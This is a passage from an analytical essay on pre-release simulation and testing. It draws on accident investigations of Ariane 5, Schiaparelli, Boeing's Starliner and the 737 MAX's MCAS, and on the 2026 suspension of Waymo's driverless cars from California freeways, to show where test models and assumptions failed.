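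UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, states the requirement more briefly. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results correlate with physical tests. UN Regulation 171, on assistance systems that leave the driver responsible, includes credibility principles similar to the EU's.

The EU regulation also requires the validation scenarios to cover the conditions of the virtual tests as far as possible. That qualification matters most for emergencies, because no manufacturer can stage a real high-speed collision with a pedestrian to validate a simulated one.

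## What accident investigations found about the models

After an accident, official investigators have the flight recordings, the software and the test plans, so they can often identify which pre-release evidence was wrong.

### Ariane 5: a test without the real inertial unit

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 s after the start of its flight sequence. Its main computer steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The computer got the rocket's attitude (the direction it points) and movement from an inertial unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

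The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to software that came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the inertial reference unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 s after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

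The function converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value grew in proportion, a peak of a quarter of the limit on Ariane 4 would become a peak 25% over the limit on Ariane 5. The conversion failed in the backup unit after 36.7 s and in the active unit about 0.05 s later. Each time, the software shut down the unit's processor, as its specification required after any such error. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

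The developers had looked for this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier tested the unit thoroughly for environmental conditions but never on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

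Closed-loop simulation was the other main chance to find the fault. Engineers ran a large number of complete simulated flights with much of the real equipment connected, as in hardware-in-the-loop testing, but software models took the place of both inertial units. The original plan was to include the real units and feed them simulated signals. In 1992 the project dropped that plan for four reasons:

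- The supplier would already have qualified the units on their own.
- The test electronics could not produce signals as precise as the navigation software needed.
- Only a model could simulate the ways a unit might fail.
- The units worked in steps of 1 ms and the simulation in steps of 6 ms, which made them harder to connect.

The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision risky. It would have given up some precision to check the whole system together, since engineers could demonstrate the precision by separate analysis. The models supplied the outputs of a working unit without repeating its internal calculations, so no number of simulated flights could have revealed the overflow. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's actual software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

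### Schiaparelli: a parachute outside the modelled range

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that reached Mars in October 2016. Its software had to decide when to drop the parachute and how long to fire the braking engines. It kept track of the lander's attitude by adding up the rotation rates from an inertial unit. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the angle between the axis and the vertical to find the height.

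In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) summarises the findings of the inquiry board he chaired. The developers had relied on one simulator to check the whole descent, running it many times with randomly varied conditions. The simulator's parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that occur at supersonic speed.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, within the predicted range. The lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second and briefly turned faster than the inertial unit could measure, so the unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate instead of swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the computed attitude was wrong by about 165°, which is almost upside down.

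The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a radar distance of 3.7 km gives a height of −3.6 km. The software detected that the radar and the inertial unit disagreed, but its designers had treated any such disagreement as a radar fault. Since the lander could not land without the radar, the software used the reading anyway. It did not check whether the attitude was wrong. Because the calculated height was below ground, the software dropped the parachute, fired the engines for only 3 s and switched them off. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

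The developers believed that the flag stayed up for 15 ms, but nobody recorded the real duration when accepting the unit or tested the unit's behaviour at the limit afterwards. If the limit were 150° per second, a 15 ms flag would add an error of about 2°, while an error of 165° would take 1.1 s to build up. The test bench for the electronics could not have exposed the problem because, like Ariane's, it left the physical inertial unit out of the closed loop. Engineers connected the unit only for electrical checks.

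More simulator runs would not have helped, and the board calls Monte Carlo results meaningless if one of the underlying models is unrepresentative. However, rotation rates above 150° per second in some runs were a warning sign, and nobody had examined the worst conditions around those runs. NASA's experience with supersonic parachutes also suggested that such motion was likely. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the parachute's opening with its own, more detailed model, and the lander turned faster than the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs.

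The board recommended adding worst-case analysis to the random runs, along with simple checks in the software, for example that height cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. The board thought a landing might have been possible even with the attitude lost, because the radar could have helped recover it.

### Starliner: a mission tested in pieces

In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner, a capsule designed to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital test flight, without a crew. The capsule set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket, but it read the rocket's clock too early, so its own clock was about 11 hours wrong. As a result, the software didn't fire the engines on time to reach the planned orbit after separation. The capsule used too much propellant to continue to the station and landed safely two days later.

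Boeing had tested the mission in separate pieces. Its joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated, and other tests covered later phases. A test that begins partway through a mission needs a starting clock value, and testers would normally set the correct one. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told reporters in February 2020 that continuing the joint test through to the engine burn would have revealed the fault.

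The clock error prompted engineers to recheck the rest of the software while the capsule was still in orbit. They found a second error, which could have made the discarded service module bump into the capsule before re-entry, and corrected it in time.

### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots with one symptom instead of many

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added control software called MCAS. When a sensor reported too large an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal tail surface. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors on any one flight.

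A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both aircraft, the left angle-of-attack sensor read too high, by about 20° on the first and 59° on the second, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had asked pilots to assess a false activation of MCAS in an engineering simulator. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor behind it. In the accidents, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The accident crews therefore had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first,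 while Boeing's test pilots had only one problem to recognise.

The tests may also have been too mild. Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6° at a time and later raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed. The stabilizer could move only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations at the higher limit were enough to reach the stop. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, finds that Boeing simulated the 0.6° movement but never the 2.5° one. The NTSB gives a slightly different account, in which pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator after the change and left its rating unchanged.

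Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within 3 s, pulling back on the control column and then cancelling the remaining force with the electric trim switches, which move the stabilizer. The Lion Air captain pulled back in less than 2 s the first time, about as Boeing expected. Contrary to the assumption, he used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 s.

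MCAS could also activate again 5 s after the pilots released the trim switches. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to cancel each one completely. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. After the first officer took over, his corrections were too small, and the force needed to hold the nose up reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow.

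A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They switched off the electric stabilizer controls only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, although a third pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. They landed safely. Neither crew knew about MCAS, because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of the pilots' manual.

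The assumption about pilots mattered because it determined the hazard rating. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", which allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours and does not require the most detailed failure analyses. A "hazardous" rating would have allowed one in 10 million flight hours. Based on the single sensor fault in the 737 MAX fleet up to the Lion Air crash, KNKT estimates a failure rate of one in a million hours, which is within the limit for "major" but exceeds the limit for "hazardous".

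One fault is too little evidence for a reliable rate. KNKT also counts 25 stall warnings at or soon after take-off in 240 million flight hours across all 737s, mostly due to faults in these sensors. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is roughly the stricter limit. But a failure that can destroy the aircraft counts as "catastrophic", and the limit for that category is one in a billion. Both estimated rates are far higher. Under realistic assumptions about the pilots, a design that depended on one sensor would not have been acceptable.

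After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to switch off the stabilizer controls. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew switched them off, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that the crew switched the controls back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

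The fault in the original tests was the scenario that Boeing chose to run, since the simulator could reproduce much of the difficulty. When the Lion Air investigators replayed the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator, the pilots found that calls from air traffic control alone added significantly to their workload. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) also relied partly on Boeing's simulator to evaluate the repaired system.

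### Waymo's freeway pause

A more recent case involves driverless cars, but there is much less evidence about its causes. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a video had shown one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second such halt in 2026. The company says nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything, Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

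The DMV acted on what the cars did on the road, which is little evidence of how Waymo tested them. Waymo's simulations may have omitted closures of this kind, represented them unrealistically, or shown the problem without leading to an adequate fix. Only someone with access to the company's test records could tell which, so it is premature to call this case a failure of simulation.

An average crash rate can reveal little about how a car handles a particular situation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles and human drivers 4.06 times. Those rates don't count cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything.

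Even actual crashes in construction zones might hardly change the overall crash rate. If one mile in a thousand passed a closure, and the cars crashed there ten times as often as human drivers do on average, the overall rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.32, still 67% below the human rate. The good record and the DMV's finding can therefore both be right.

### Which part of the claim failed

The table sorts mismatches from the four aerospace cases by the part of the safety claim that each one undermined.

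| Part of the claim | Case | Assumed or tested | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Starliner | Later phases begin with the right time | Clock about 11 hours wrong |
| Plant | Ariane 5 | Horizontal speed as on Ariane 4 | Built up five times as fast |
| Plant | Schiaparelli | Parachute with a steady canopy area | Area changed rapidly |
| People | 737 MAX | Pilots fully cancel each activation | Corrections late or too small |
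| Required behaviour | Ariane 5 | Shut the unit down after any error | Both units stopped at once |
| Deployed system | Schiaparelli | Flag lasts 15 ms | Flag lasted far longer |
| Deployed system | 737 MAX | Alert when the two sensors disagree | Alert missing on many aircraft |

Most of these systems failed in more than one way, and the failures depended on each other. Ariane's overflow would have been harmless if the inertial reference unit had kept sending its best estimate, as the Board recommended for future systems. Schiaparelli's wrong parachute model mattered only because the saturation flag stayed set for so long.

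The closed-loop tests for Ariane and Schiaparelli both lacked a real inertial unit because including one is difficult and expensive. A unit on a laboratory bench does not accelerate like a rocket or swing under a parachute, so engineers have to feed it artificial signals. The components that are hardest to include in a closed-loop test are therefore the most likely to be left out, however important they are.

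The cases mostly support Leveson's claim that software accidents come from wrong requirements and seldom from coding errors. Ariane's units shut down as specified, Schiaparelli's software performed as its designers expected, and MCAS responded to a false reading as it would have to a true one. The missing alert on the 737 MAX is a partial exception. Boeing's certified design included the alert on every aircraft, but a subcontractor's software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. KNKT calls this an implementation error. The missing alert did not cause MCAS to activate, but it made the faulty sensor harder for Lion Air's engineers to find.

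### What accident reports leave out

Inquiries examine systems that failed, so they cannot show how often a particular shortcut leads to failure. Suppose 200 projects replaced a real component with a model in their final tests, and two of them lost a vehicle as a result. The accident reports would describe the two losses but not the 198 successes, so readers could not tell from them that the risk was 1%.

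Successful flights can leave the same weaknesses undetected. Ariane 4 flew with the unprotected conversion but never failed this way, because its trajectory kept the value within the limit. Schiaparelli's inquiry board thought that with a 15 ms flag Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely, and that nobody would then have discovered the faulty parachute model. Engineers would have counted that landing as evidence for the simulator, and the next ExoMars lander was due to use a parachute model based on Schiaparelli's.

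Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. Before a launch it is one of thousands of possible tests, and the Ariane Board notes that design errors of this kind are hard to detect in reviews. Even a test that seems an obvious omission might not have helped. Schiaparelli's developers had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but the inquiry found that it would not have revealed the problem because the drop would have been slower than sound.

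A fairer standard is whether people had reason at the time to do the missing test. Ariane's engineers did, since they had recognised the value of including the real units and planned to do so. There was also reason to test the assumptions about pilots behind MCAS. As the NTSB points out, a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had called for better ways to check how people respond to failures.

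Failures that simulation prevented rarely lead to a public inquiry. The ACAS X stress tests found a coordination flaw in simulated encounters, which put no passengers at risk. The Ariane Board estimates that reviews in a programme of Ariane's size resolve thousands of problems before flight. Accident reports therefore make pre-release testing look less effective than it is, and they don't show by how much.

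The reports also have narrower limits. The Ariane Board did not review the whole launcher. The NTSB wrote before either crash investigation had finished, and relied on preliminary accident reports and Boeing's own description of its tests. The investigators also had more data on the vehicles than on the engineers' reasoning, and had to reconstruct the engineers' decisions years later from documents and interviews.

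Accident records are still useful for testing models, as the records of the solar plant disconnections were. Reproducing the Ariane failure confirmed the investigators' explanation of it, and engineers could test any repair to the software against the recorded flight.
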